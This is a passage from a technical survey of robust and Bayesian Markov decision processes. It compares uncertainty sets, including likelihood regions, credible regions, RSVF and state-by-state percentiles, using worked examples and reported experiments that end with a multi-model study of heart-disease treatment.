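For a single state-action pair with n observations and observed frequencies f, the drop in log-likelihood at p equals n × D(f‖p). A likelihood region for one pair is therefore the set of distributions p with D(f‖p) ≤ c/n. Nilim and El Ghaoui also consider the relative-entropy ball, which reverses the arguments to give D(p‖q) ≤ γ, where q is a reference distribution.

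The order of the arguments matters most for events that have not been observed. Suppose a drone has flown 100 times without a loss. The 95% likelihood region allows a loss probability of up to 1.9%. A relative-entropy ball around the observed frequencies q rules out a loss, however large γ is, because D(p‖q) is infinite if p gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under q. Nilim and El Ghaoui require every entry of q to be positive. Raw frequencies often don't meet this requirement, but the posterior mean under a Dirichlet prior does.

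Both sets are easy to plan with. The distribution with the lowest expected value in the relative-entropy ball is proportional to qⱼ e^(−vⱼ/λ), where vⱼ is the value of next state j. This is the exponential weighting of the entropic risk measure, applied to next states instead of transition functions. If the data include the worst next state, the worst distribution in the likelihood region is proportional to fⱼ/(vⱼ − μ), with μ below the lowest value. In both cases, the planner only has to find one number, λ or μ, which it can do by bisection. Nilim and El Ghaoui show that computing a robust plan over N steps takes only about log(N/ε) times as long as computing an ordinary one, where ε is the tolerated error.

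### Credible regions from posterior samples

Petrik and Russell build a credible region directly from the posterior. For each state-action pair, they draw a ball around the posterior mean p̄ and make it as small as the required probability allows. They measure distance by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities, which is at most 2. The radius is

ψ(s, a) = the smallest ψ for which Pr(‖p − p̄‖₁ > ψ | data) < δ/(SA),

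where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The division by SA is the equal split of the permitted error described earlier. No formula gives this radius, but sampling does:

1. Draw a large number of next-state distributions for the pair from the posterior.
2. Average them to get the centre of the ball.
3. Compute the L1 distance from each sample to the centre, and sort the distances.
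4. Take as the radius the distance that only a fraction δ/(SA) of the samples exceed.

The method works with any prior the planner can sample from, including the hierarchical and parametric ones. It also works with Dirichlet parameters below 1.

The planner needs enough samples to estimate each ball's radius reliably. Petrik and Russell drew 1,000 for each state-action pair. One of their test problems, about controlling a growing population, has 20 states and two actions. At 90% confidence, δ/(SA) is 0.1/40 = 0.0025, so only two or three samples lie outside each ball, and the radius depends heavily on where they fall. With 1,000 pairs and 95% confidence, the planner would need 20,000 samples for each pair to expect even one outside the ball. Petrik and Russell's proof assumes that she draws enough samples for the error in the radius not to matter.

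### How large the sets are

Without a prior, a standard choice is an L1 ball around the observed frequencies that is large enough whatever the true distribution is. Petrik and Russell give its radius as

√( (2/n) log(S A 2^S / δ) ),

where n is the number of observations of the pair. They also derive a smaller radius, with S²A in place of S A 2^S, for problems in which the planner knows in advance how the states rank by value.

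Take their earlier example, with three states, one action and counts of 3, 2 and 5, and suppose the next states are worth 0, 5 and 10. Under the true probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the expected value is 6. At 90% confidence, with δ split three ways in every row, the sets compare as follows:

| Uncertainty set | L1 radius | Worst expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution-free | 1.05 | 0.88 |
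| Distribution-free, known ranking | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| Likelihood region | not a ball | 2.48 |
| Credible region, uniform prior | 0.62 | 2.67 |

The worst-case distribution in an L1 ball moves probability equal to half the radius from the best states to the worst. With the distribution-free radius, this removes the best state's entire probability of 0.5, although half the observed transitions led there. If the guarantee has to cover only one state-action pair, δ doesn't need to be split, and the distribution-free radius falls to 0.94 and the credible radius to 0.50.

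The distribution-free radius also grows quickly with the number of states, because 2^S is inside the logarithm. With 100 states, four actions and 95% confidence, shrinking the radius to 0.1 takes about 15,700 observations of every state-action pair.

In exchange, the distribution-free guarantee needs no prior. Whatever the true transition function is, at least 90% of possible data sets would produce an uncertainty set that contains it. The credible region has a 90% probability of containing the true function given the data the planner has, but only if the prior is right. With the expert prior of Dirichlet(30, 10, 10), the same counts give a much smaller radius of about 0.29, but the true distribution is 0.50 from the centre, so the region excludes it. The likelihood region also needs no prior, but it relies on a large-sample approximation that is rough with ten observations.

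The credible region is the natural choice for a planner who trusts her prior and can sample from the posterior, but it is still conservative. In Petrik and Russell's tests, guarantees from 95% credible regions never failed, even though the 95% level allows up to 5% of them to fail.

### The cost of making a set rectangular

The relative-entropy formula for one pair extends to the whole transition function. The total drop in log-likelihood is

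ℓₘₐₓ − ℓ(P) = Σ n(s, a) D(f(s, a)‖P(s, a)),

where n(s, a) is the number of observations of each pair and f(s, a) the observed frequencies. The joint likelihood region requires this sum to be at most c. All the pairs therefore draw on the same budget, so a large error in one leaves less room for errors in the others. This makes the region non-rectangular, and the robust Bellman equation does not apply to it.

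Nilim and El Ghaoui deal with this by projecting the region onto each state-action pair. The projection for a pair contains every distribution that the joint region allows there when all the other pairs match their observed frequencies. Each pair can then use the whole allowance c by itself, and a rectangular adversary uses it in all of them at once.

Suppose a drone flies a route of ten legs, and past flights completed each leg in 90 out of 100 attempts. The best estimate for the whole trip is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. There are ten unknown probabilities, so c is 9.15 for a 95% region. The worst cases are:

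| 95% uncertainty set | Success rate on each leg | Whole trip |
|---|---|---|
| Joint likelihood region | 0.855 | 0.21 |
| Separate 99.5% region for each leg | 0.796 | 0.10 |
| Joint region projected onto each leg | 0.727 | 0.04 |

The joint region allows a success rate of 0.727 on any single leg, but only if the other nine stay at 0.9, which gives the whole trip a success rate of 0.28. The adversary can lower the trip's success rate further by spreading the budget evenly across the legs. The projected set allows 0.727 on all ten legs, although estimation errors on separate legs are independent and would rarely be this large on all of them at once.

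The middle row is also rectangular and has the same 95% coverage as the other two. A planner who needs a rectangular set should therefore build it pair by pair, as Petrik and Russell do, rather than project a joint region. The difference grows with the size of the problem. In the model used by Nilim and colleagues, five possible storms give 32 weather states and 992 free probabilities, so c is about 533 for a 95% region. After projection, the set could allow a probability as low as 0.2% for an outcome that occurred in 90 of a state's 100 observations. Separate regions for the 32 states would each need a c of only about 30.

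Even the joint region is not tight. With a uniform prior for each leg, the 95% guarantee for the ten-leg trip is about 0.26, but the region gives only 0.21.

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, criticised an early version of Nilim and El Ghaoui's work for using the robust Bellman equation without discussing rectangularity. He calls rectangularity a kind of independence assumption and warns that it is not always appropriate. Nilim and El Ghaoui do acknowledge that they derive their region assuming a static transition function, but then let nature change it at every step because the static problem seems too hard to solve. They prove that in discounted problems the loss from this approximation shrinks geometrically as the horizon grows. The projection is thus the more serious source of excess caution.

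The alternative is to keep the joint region and accept harder computation. In *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) point out that with plenty of data, the smallest possible confidence sets for the transition function are non-rectangular ellipsoids around the maximum likelihood estimate. Finding a policy's worst case over such a set is NP-hard, and they give two methods for it. A randomised search finds the true worst case but is slow, while a faster method approximates it with an error that depends on how far the set is from rectangular. They then alternate between finding the worst case and improving the policy, which brings the policy within ε of the best in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving the error can take 16 times as many rounds.

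Making a set rectangular sometimes doesn't make decisions any more conservative. This is true in the earlier case where a single unknown distribution of the next state applies everywhere and the rewards don't depend on the next state. Grand-Clément shows that, with the same condition on the rewards, it is also true when the distribution after each action is a known mixture of several unknown distributions, called factors, that can vary independently of one another.

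### Limiting how many states deviate at once

A planner without a full prior may still believe that her estimates are unlikely to be wrong in many states at once. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) turns this belief into an uncertainty set. Each state has an estimated next-state distribution for every action and a set of possible deviations from those estimates. Any of these deviations may occur, but in at most K states. Setting K to 0 gives ordinary planning with the estimates, and setting it to the number of states gives the usual rectangular set.

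The limit can make a large difference. Suppose each leg of a ten-leg route normally succeeds with probability 0.99, but with probability 0.80 if there are local gusts. A rectangular adversary puts gusts on every leg, so the route succeeds with probability of about 0.11. If at most two legs can have gusts, the worst-case probability is 0.99⁸ × 0.80², or about 0.59.

To choose K, Mannor and colleagues assume that each state deviates independently with some known probability. Let M be the sum of these probabilities, which is the expected number of deviations, and let L = log(1/δ). They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of deviations is at most

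M + (L/3)(1 + √(1 + 18M/L)).

If each of 100 states deviates with probability 2%, M is 2, and the formula gives a limit of K = 8 at 99% confidence. The exact binomial calculation gives K = 6. With either limit, the set of transition functions with at most K deviations has a prior probability of at least 99%. The worst case over this set is therefore a lower bound on the 99% guarantee, by the same proof as for a credible region.

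Mannor and colleagues' method needs no distribution over transition functions, which they count as an advantage. But choosing K requires a judgement about how often states deviate and whether they do so together, which is a kind of prior. Assuming that they deviate independently is the riskier part of that judgement. If one storm makes all 100 states deviate at once with probability 2%, the expected number of deviations is 2, the same as if each state deviated independently with probability 2%, but the number of deviations exceeds any K below 100 2% of the time.

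### When the limit keeps the problem tractable

Finding the best policy is NP-hard if the deviations are static, meaning that nature picks the K states once and the planner never observes its choice. This is true even when each state's uncertainty set is a line segment. Mannor and colleagues found a fast algorithm only for the case where the rewards are uncertain and the transition probabilities are known.

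The problem becomes tractable if nature chooses during the run and the planner sees each deviation after it happens. The limit then applies to the number of time steps with a deviation, and the planner adds the number d of deviations still available to the state. With t as the current step, the value function is

vₜ(s, d) = maxₐ min{ Q₀(s, a, d), min over p in U(s, a) of Qₚ(s, a, d − 1) }.

Q₀ is the expected reward plus future value under the estimated distribution, with d deviations left. Qₚ is the same quantity under a deviation p, which leaves d − 1 deviations. When d = 0, only Q₀ is available. The planner solves the equation backwards from the last step, and the computation grows in proportion to K.

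This version is more cautious than the static one. Suppose an action can lead to either of two states, and nature has one deviation left. In the static version, nature must decide in advance which state to damage, but here it can wait until the process reaches one.

The planner must also know when a deviation has happened. In Mannor and colleagues' example, a helicopter pilot can see a storm. Without such a signal, the planner can infer deviations from outcomes that would be very rare under the estimates, and allow nature one or two extra deviations in case some of those outcomes were chance. As Grand-Clément stresses, the planner in an ordinary robust MDP sees only states and actions, and can often infer little from a single transition about the distribution behind it.

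Mannor and colleagues tested the method on a shop that orders stock every day for 100 days. The shop holds up to 20 items, buys them at 5 each and sells them at 50. It pays steeply rising costs for unsold stock and for customers it turns away. About ten customers come on a normal day, but on rush days 20 arrive at once. The researchers simulated 100,000 runs for each of three daily rush probabilities. When the limit on how many rushes to plan for was close to the expected number, the policy earned about as much as the best policy for a planner who knew the rush probability. Planning for no rushes did worse, as did planning for a possible rush every day.

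The simulated rushes were independent from day to day, as the theory assumes, and a planner who knew their expected number could have solved an ordinary MDP instead. The test still shows that a moderate limit can recover most of the earnings lost to worst-case planning. However, it measured average earnings, and the limit that maximizes those is lower than the one required for a guarantee. For example, if a rush has a 5% chance each day, the expected number in 100 days is 5, but the formula gives a limit of 13 at 99% confidence.

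Counting deviations makes less sense if every estimate is slightly wrong, because even tiny errors would use up the limit. For this case, Mannor and colleagues weight each deviation by its size, so moving a tenth of the way from the estimate to the edge of the set counts as a tenth of a deviation. The planner can solve this version approximately by rounding the unused part of the limit to a grid of values.

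Grand-Clément describes a generalisation called k-rectangularity, for problems in which the process visits each state at most once. As the planner learns the transition probabilities in the states she has visited, the set of possibilities for the remaining states may shrink. An uncertainty set is k-rectangular if, for any group of remaining states, she could be left with at most k different sets of possibilities. She can then add a label for the current set to the state and plan backwards, which multiplies the number of states by at most k. An ordinary rectangular set has k = 1, because learning about one state reveals nothing about the others. A set that allows at most K deviations has k = K + 1.

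This method gives the right answer for the two-leg flight in an unchanging wind. Before take-off, the wind on the flight home could be a headwind or a tailwind, and after the first leg only one of these remains possible, so k is 3. Planning backwards with these labels gives the true worst case of 0.792 instead of 0.64, so the planner sends the drone instead of the van. However, the drone must measure the wind on the way out, because a safe arrival is only weak evidence of the wind's direction. If the uncertainty set has many links between states, k can be so large that the extra states make planning impractical.

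## Fitting the set to the policy's own values

A credible region leaves out the least plausible transition functions, whether or not they are harmful. Suppose the drone's forecaster adds fog to the list and gives calm, wind, storm and fog the probabilities 0.900, 0.082, 0.010 and 0.008. In fog, both routes succeed as often as in calm weather. A planner who adds models in order of probability needs calm, wind and storm to reach 99%. Her region includes the storm and leaves out only the harmless fog, so she takes the long route. But calm, wind and fog also add up to 99%, and over that set the short route guarantees 0.95. Both sets give a valid 99% guarantee, but the second guarantee is better because its set uses the permitted 1% of error to leave out the most harmful model.

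### Why a credible region is larger than necessary

When the true transition function lies in a credible region, the worst case over the region is a correct lower bound for every policy and every value function at once. Petrik and Russell argue that the planner needs much less, because she will use only one policy. Take a single state-action pair, let p* be its true next-state distribution, and write p·v for the expected value Σ p(s′) v(s′). A credible region U guarantees that

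Pr( min over p in U of p·v ≤ p*·v, for all v at once ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The planner only needs

Pr( min over p in U of p·v̂ ≤ p*·v̂ ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where v̂ is the robust value function of the policy she ends up with. Once she has the data, v̂ is a fixed list of numbers, and only p* is uncertain.

*Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gupta, 2015) introduced this argument geometrically for single decisions. For a fixed v, let t be the worst-case expected value over the region. The guarantee holds for every distribution whose expected value is at least t, and these distributions fill a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. The region lies inside the half-space and touches the boundary. Any posterior probability inside the half-space but outside the region is protection beyond the 1 − δ the planner wanted.

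This effect can be large, as a Gaussian posterior in ten dimensions shows. The squared distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, follows a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom, whose 95th percentile is 18.3, so the 95% region is an ellipsoid that reaches 4.28 standard deviations from the mean in every direction. If the return is a weighted sum of the ten unknowns, its worst case over the ellipsoid is 4.28 standard deviations below its mean. But the return is a single number, and its 5% quantile is only 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. The ellipsoid makes the margin 2.6 times as wide as necessary, and a guarantee meant to fail 5% of the time fails about once in 100,000. An ellipsoid that reaches only 1.645 standard deviations would give each weighted sum exactly the intended 95% guarantee, although it holds only about 1% of the posterior probability.

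The ratio grows roughly with the square root of the number of free probabilities. At the 95% level it is 1.7 for three, 2.6 for ten, 3.4 for twenty, and 6.7 for a distribution over 100 next states. Gupta proves that with plenty of data, every credible region is too large by at least this factor in some direction. The ratio is smaller at stricter levels. At 99.9%, for example, it is 1.76 for ten free probabilities. Strict levels are common in robust MDPs because the planner splits δ among many state-action pairs.

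These results require the quantity of interest to be linear or concave in the unknown probabilities, and Gupta shows that the advantage can disappear when it is convex. Each step of the Bellman equation is linear in the transition function, although a policy's whole return is not. The methods below compare the robust and true values one step at a time.

Gupta also gives a ready-made smaller set for a Dirichlet posterior. It has the same shape as the likelihood region described earlier, but uses the posterior mean in place of the observed frequencies and the sum of the posterior's parameters in place of the number of observations. The likelihood region's allowance c grows with the number of next states. At 95% confidence, c is 9.15 for 11 next states, but Gupta proves that log 20, or about 3.0, is enough for any number of next states if the set only has to protect each value function separately.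 With three next states the two allowances are equal, so the planner gains nothing.

### Safety half-spaces

Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF ("robustification with sensible value functions"), fits each uncertainty set to a short list of value functions that the planner might end up with.

If the planner knew v, she could find the best possible guarantee for a state-action pair. This guarantee, g(v), is the largest number such that p*·v is at least g(v) with posterior probability at least 1 − δ/(SA). She could estimate it by drawing next-state distributions p from the posterior, computing p·v for each one and taking the δ/(SA) quantile of the results. In the earlier example with counts of 3, 2 and 5, a uniform prior and next states worth 0, 5 and 10, g(v) is 3.59, while the credible region at the same confidence level guaranteed only 2.67.

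The safety half-space for v is then

K(v) = { p : p·v ≤ g(v) }.

An uncertainty set is safe for v if it contains at least one member of K(v), because the set's worst case is then no higher than g(v). The set doesn't have to contain the true distribution.

The robust value function depends on the uncertainty sets, which should in turn depend on the value function. One way to avoid this circularity is to keep only the distributions that satisfy p·v ≥ g(v) for every possible v. This works for a Gaussian posterior and for a Dirichlet posterior with two next states, but Gupta shows that it can fail with three or more. The resulting set may be too small, so that for some v its worst case is higher than g(v) and the guarantee is false.

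### The loop

RSVF builds up the list of value functions as it goes:

1. Start the list with one guess. The first version of the method, which Russel and Petrik (2018) presented in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, uses the optimal values under the posterior mean.
2. For each state-action pair, find the safety half-space of every value function on the list.
3. For each pair, find the smallest L1 ball that touches all of these half-spaces. The centre can be anywhere, and a linear program finds it together with the radius.
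4. Solve the robust MDP over these balls to get a policy and its robust value function v̂.
5. Check whether every ball also touches the half-space K(v̂). If so, stop and return the policy and v̂. If not, add v̂ to the list and go back to step 2.

With one value function on the list, the smallest ball has radius zero, so it is a single distribution. That distribution can be any member of the half-space, including some that are much worse than necessary. The 2018 version avoids these worse choices by requiring the ball to touch the half-space's boundary.

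The example with counts of 3, 2 and 5 shows how a ball grows. Suppose the list contains Petrik and Russell's illustrative value functions, (0, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 0). At the same confidence level as before, the first half-space requires the third state's probability to be at most 0.22. The second requires 2p₁ + p₂ to be at most 0.44, which is possible only if the third state's probability is at least 0.56. No distribution satisfies both conditions, so the ball has to reach from one half-space to the other. Its radius is 0.34, compared with 0.62 for the credible region. The ball contains neither the true distribution nor the posterior mean, but its worst case is safe for both value functions. In Russel and Petrik's slides on the method, the next value function is (3, 1, 0). The ball already touches that half-space, because 3p₁ + p₂ is never smaller than 2p₁ + p₂, so the loop can stop.

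### Why the result is safe

The proof starts from the stopping test, which ensures that every ball touches K(v̂) when the loop stops. The worst expected value in each ball is therefore at most g(v̂). For each pair, the true expected value is at least g(v̂) with probability 1 − δ/(SA), so the bound holds for all SA pairs at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose it does hold for all of them. Starting from v̂, one round of robust value iteration for the chosen policy returns v̂. A round that uses the true transition probabilities returns at least as much in every state. Further rounds with the true probabilities never lower the values, and they converge to the policy's true value function. So v̂ is a lower bound on the true values.

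This proof requires v̂ to stay fixed while the true probabilities vary, as it does under a posterior. In a guarantee without a prior, v̂ varies with the data, and Petrik and Russell say that RSVF does not work in that setting. Their theorem also doesn't show that the guaranteed return is high, since a planner could get a safe guarantee with no data by assuming the lowest reward at every step.

The loop may never stop, because each pass can produce a value function that fails the test and makes the balls move again. Petrik and Russell's program switches to credible regions after 100 passes. They also suggest using credible regions only for the state-action pairs that fail the test, but this changes v̂, so the planner should repeat the test for the other pairs. Russel and Petrik also suggest stopping once RSVF's guarantee falls below that of the credible region.

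### The 2019 experiments

Petrik and Russell compared RSVF with credible regions and distribution-free sets on simulated data, using 1,000 posterior samples for each state and action. They measured the gap between the return each method guaranteed and the return of the best policy under the true transition function.

Their simplest test was a single Bellman update from one state to five next states worth 1 to 5, with a uniform Dirichlet prior and 200 simulated datasets. Credible regions gave a smaller gap than either kind of distribution-free set, and RSVF gave the smallest. At 95% confidence, RSVF's guaranteed value was too high about 5% of the time, as intended, while the other robust methods' guaranteed values were never too high. The Gaussian calculation explains why a credible region would so rarely fail. With four free probabilities, a 95% ellipsoid reaches 3.08 standard deviations,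 and a guaranteed value that far below the mean is too high about once in 1,000 times. RSVF had an advantage in this test because the next states' values were given in advance and it needed only one pass. The results were similar in the stock-control version.

The other two tests used full MDPs. In RiverSwim, a standard problem in which a swimmer moves along a river, Petrik and Russell ran 100 repetitions with a uniform prior. Credible regions brought little gain there, but RSVF did much better. In the population-control problem, a manager decides at each step whether to pay for a treatment that slows a species' growth, and the prior contains a model of that growth. Credible regions made good use of this prior, and RSVF improved on them. In the 2018 version of this test, RSVF's bounds were tighter by almost a factor of two.

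No robust method, including RSVF, violated its guarantee in either full problem, so RSVF's guarantees were still too conservative. Russel and Petrik give three reasons: the method splits the permitted error among all state-action pairs, the balls only approximate the best sets, and the sets are rectangular.

### Changing the shape of a credible region

Another way to reduce the excess is to keep the credible region but choose its shape with the value function in mind. Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019), in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, replace the ordinary L1 distance with a weighted one:

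Σᵢ wᵢ |pᵢ − p̄ᵢ| ≤ ψ,

where p̄ is the posterior mean. A large weight on a next state leaves little room for its probability to change.

The relevant measure of the set's size is its span, the largest difference in expected value between two of its members. Two sets with the same volume can have very different spans. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, a longer treatment of the same idea, proves that the robust guarantee falls short of the best percentile guarantee by at most the largest span divided by 1 − γ.

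In an example from that work, an action leads to one of three states. The first two each have a value of 0.25, the third has a value of −1, and the posterior is Dirichlet(10, 10, 1). Most of the uncertainty is about how the probability divides between the first two states, which doesn't matter because their values are equal. An ordinary L1 ball has to be large enough to cover this uncertainty, so it also lets the probability of the third state rise far. Giving the third state four times the weight of the others raised the 80% guarantee from −0.06 to 0.16.

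Russel and colleagues show that the best weights for an upper bound on the span are proportional to |zᵢ − λ|, where zᵢ is the reward plus discounted value of next state i and λ is a reference value. Next states with values far from λ therefore get the largest weights. Setting λ halfway between the best and worst values, the natural choice for an unweighted ball, would give all the weights in the three-state example the same size and change nothing. The weights in that example correspond to λ = 0.

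The full method has four steps:

1. Solve the ordinary MDP under the posterior mean to get rough values.
2. Compute the weights for each state-action pair from these values.
3. Use posterior samples to find the smallest ψ at which each weighted ball holds the required probability.
4. Solve the robust MDP over the weighted balls.

The procedure has no loop that might fail to stop. The third step also keeps the guarantee valid even if the rough values are poor, because the sets are still credible regions, but the guarantee is then lower than it could be.

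*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* tested the method on five problems at 95% confidence. The losses below are the shortfall of the guarantee from the best return under the posterior mean, as a share of that return:

| Problem | Equal weights | Optimised weights |
|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 |
| Population control | 5.24 | 1.84 |
| Stock control | 0.97 | 0.90 |
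| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.77 | 0.12 |

The loss fell by a factor of 2.8 on average (geometric mean). It hardly changed for the stock problem, although the guaranteed return for stock control rose from 295 to 419 in an earlier test by Russel and colleagues. The method also works without a prior, with an average improvement of a factor of 1.6, but the theory then requires the planner to choose the weights from different data than she uses to choose the set's size.

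### Taking percentiles state by state

Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do without an explicit uncertainty set. They put the percentile inside the Bellman equation:

v(s) = maxₐ q_α( Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)] )

Here q_α is the value that the expression in brackets meets or exceeds with posterior probability 1 − α. To solve the equation, the planner samples transition functions from the posterior. In each round of value iteration, she computes the expected value of every action under every sampled function, takes the α-quantile for each action and keeps the action with the highest quantile.

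This is a nested risk measure, and nested percentiles can be too high, as the two-leg flight with independent winds showed. Lobo and colleagues prevent this by setting α = δ/S, and they prove that the resulting values are all below the true ones with probability at least 1 − δ. For the two-leg flight, a permitted error of 10% becomes 5% per leg. Each leg has a headwind with probability 10%, so its 95% guarantee is 0.80. The guarantee computed for the trip is therefore 0.64, which is below the true 90% guarantee of 0.792. The planner can divide δ by S instead of SA because a policy that doesn't randomise takes only one action in each state.

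Lobo and colleagues prove that their equation is equivalent to a robust MDP in which the set for each state-action pair contains every distribution with p·v at least as high as the quantile. The same iteration computes v and the sets, so their circular dependence, which RSVF has to work around, is not a problem. They compared their method with credible regions but not with RSVF, though the guarantees can be compared from the definitions. A set that is safe for v cannot have a worst case above the quantile of p*·v. So with the same division of δ, the state-by-state percentile gives a guarantee in every state at least as high as those from RSVF, a credible region or a weighted credible region. If the quantile estimate is accurate, a planner has little reason to use RSVF instead.

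Accurate estimates take many samples. Lobo and colleagues also use the three-state example, and report an 80% guarantee of 0.025 for the credible region and 0.17 for the percentile. The exact percentile is 0.153, so their 0.17 and the 0.16 from the weighted ball are both slightly too high. They used only 100 posterior samples for the credible region, and an error of 0.01 or 0.02 in the percentile is normal with so few. Larger MDPs need more samples. With 100 states and δ = 0.05, α is 0.0005, and the planner needs 20,000 samples to have about ten below the quantile. If the posterior is close to Gaussian, she can instead use the mean of each action's expected value minus a fixed multiple of its standard deviation.

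In their experiments, Lobo and colleagues trained policies on one set of posterior samples and measured the 5% quantile of the return on another:

| Problem | Credible region | Weighted region | State-by-state percentile | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 67.3 | 67.9 | 68.5 | 61.8 |
| Stock control | 370 | 454 | 458 | 461 |
| Population control, small version | −5,615 | −5,290 | −3,102 | −3,647 |
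| Population control | −6,013 | −5,408 | −4,577 | −6,933 |

The last column shows a method that maximises the mean return and gives no guarantee. The percentile method did clearly better than the weighted region only in the two population problems, which differ in the number of posterior samples. The differences among the three robust methods in RiverSwim are within the margin of error. When the permitted error was 30% instead of 5%, maximising the mean did better than the percentile method in RiverSwim and population control.

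The remaining conservatism comes mostly from treating every state separately. On the earlier route of ten legs, each with 90 successes in 100 attempts, the method uses the 0.5% quantile of 0.80 for every leg and guarantees a success probability of 0.11 for the trip. Separate credible regions gave 0.10, and the true 95% guarantee is about 0.26. The gain over credible regions is small because each leg has only one free probability, so its region was hardly too large to begin with. Lobo and colleagues name the lack of links between states as their main limitation and suggest replacing the percentile in the Bellman equation with CVaR as one possible way forward.

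### Work since then

*Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets* (Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2023) applies the same idea to single decisions, using the structure of the costs to design the uncertainty set. For MDPs, the 2026 work on quantile Bayesian risk MDPs, described earlier, uses an equation much like that of Lobo and colleagues for a planner who is still collecting data. However, the theorem of Benyamine and colleagues implies that no percentile equation of this kind can give the exact percentile of the return in every MDP.

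Applied work still uses credible sets. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) plans surveillance missions in which each location may contain one of several types of threat. The planner keeps a posterior over the types at each location, drops those that are no longer plausible, and plans against the worst case over a rectangular set built from the rest. As observations rule out more types, the set shrinks and the policy becomes less cautious. But the planner chooses which types to drop by plausibility alone, regardless of how much harm they would do to the mission.

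## Weighting transition functions instead of excluding them

An uncertainty set either includes a transition function or excludes it. For the drone, a 99% credible region excludes the storm, but a 99.1% region has to include it, and the storm then determines the worst case on both routes. The planner can avoid this jump by keeping every transition function and limiting each one's influence according to its probability.

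### Averaging over several models

The simplest method of this kind maximises the average return. Steimle (2019), in *Stochastic Dynamic Optimization Under Ambiguity*, develops it for planners who have a few competing models and can't tell which is right. A multi-model MDP has a finite list of transition functions P₁, …, P_M, with weights λ₁, …, λ_M that add up to 1. The planner's problem is to

maximise Σₘ λₘ R(π, Pₘ) over the policies π.

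The planner maximises the weighted average of the returns under each model. Because one model holds throughout, this is the mean criterion under static uncertainty, which is NP-hard to maximise. The weights may come from experts or from a posterior, and a planner with no reason to favour any model can weight them equally. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (Su and Petrik, 2024) points out that the policy that maximises average return also minimises average regret, because the best return achievable under each model doesn't depend on the planner's policy.

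The best policy may need the whole history, which makes it hard to compute. On random problems with two states, two actions, two models and five steps, Steimle's exact method took 89 seconds on average and over 19 minutes in the worst case. Finding the best policy that uses only the current state and the time step took less than a second on average. Ignoring history reduced the return by less than 2% in every small problem, and by at most about 5% in 2,800 larger ones. But Steimle drew the transition probabilities at random, which makes the models fairly similar and leaves little to learn. Learning matters much more in Grand-Clément's earlier example with the good and bad states. If its two models are equally likely, learning from the first move raises the average return from 2.37 to 4.29.

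The quickest approximation averages the transition functions with the weights λₘ and solves the resulting ordinary MDP, as if the uncertainty were resampled. Steimle's Weight-Select-Update algorithm keeps the models separate and works backwards from the last step:

1. For each model, compute the value of every action, given the actions already chosen for later steps.
2. In each state, average these values over the models with the weights λₘ, and select the action with the highest average.
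3. Update each model's own value function for the selected action, and move back one step.

On Steimle's random problems, this algorithm fell short of the best policy by less than 0.01% on average and by 1.0% in the worst case. Planning with the averaged transition function fell short by 3.5% on average and by 51.9% in the worst case.

Su and Petrik criticize Weight-Select-Update for using the same weights in every state. Suppose strong gusts can force the drone down at an emergency field before it chooses a route, with probability 0.01 in calm weather, 0.05 in wind and 0.60 in a storm. From the field, the two routes have their usual success rates. Weight-Select-Update still gives the storm a weight of 1% at the field, so it picks the short route. But a drone at the field is in a storm with probability 0.31. With that chance of a storm, the long route succeeds with probability 0.89 and the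 short one with only 0.77.

Their algorithm, CADP (coordinate ascent dynamic programming), replaces λₘ with b(t, m, s), the joint probability that model m is true and that the process is in state s at step t. At the first step, b is λₘ times the probability of starting in s. After that,

b(t + 1, m, s′) = Σₛ b(t, m, s) Pₘ(s, a, s′),

where a is the action that the current policy takes in s at step t. CADP starts from some policy, such as the result of Weight-Select-Update, and computes all the b values forwards. It then works backwards, choosing in each state the action with the highest b-weighted value, and repeats both passes until the policy stops changing. The weights at step t depend only on earlier actions and the action values only on later ones, so each choice is the best available with the rest of the policy held fixed. The average return therefore never falls, and Su and Petrik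 prove that CADP never does worse than Weight-Select-Update. It may still stop at a policy that is only locally best. In their tests it clearly beat the existing methods, including some that use the history.

The first exact methods treated the problem as a mixed-integer program, a linear optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers, and could solve only small cases. In *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues (2021) present a branch-and-bound method that uses the fact that the models share only the policy. Solving each model separately gives an upper bound on what a partly specified policy could achieve, and the method drops that policy if a complete one already does better than the bound. In their experiments, this was much faster than an improved integer program.

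### Two models of heart disease

Steimle's main case study concerns patients with type 2 diabetes, who have a high risk of heart disease and stroke. Each year from age 54 to 74, a doctor decides which of six drugs for cholesterol or blood pressure to start. Two well-known studies, the Framingham Heart Study and one by the American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association (ACC/AHA), give conflicting estimates of the risk. The multi-model MDP has 4,099 states and 64 actions. Both models use the same reward, the number of quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) before the first heart attack, stroke or death, where a year counts for less if the patient has side effects.

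With equal weights, Weight-Select-Update took 11 seconds, slightly longer than solving either model alone. The table shows the QALYs that each policy gains per 1,000 patients, compared with never giving any drugs:

| Patients and policy | If ACC/AHA is right | If Framingham is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, best for ACC/AHA | 205 | 1,401 | 803 |
| Women, best for Framingham | −155 | 1,670 | 758 |
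| Women, weighted | 148 | 1,464 | 806 |
| Men, best for ACC/AHA | 696 | 1,789 | 1,242 |
| Men, best for Framingham | 562 | 1,881 | 1,221 |
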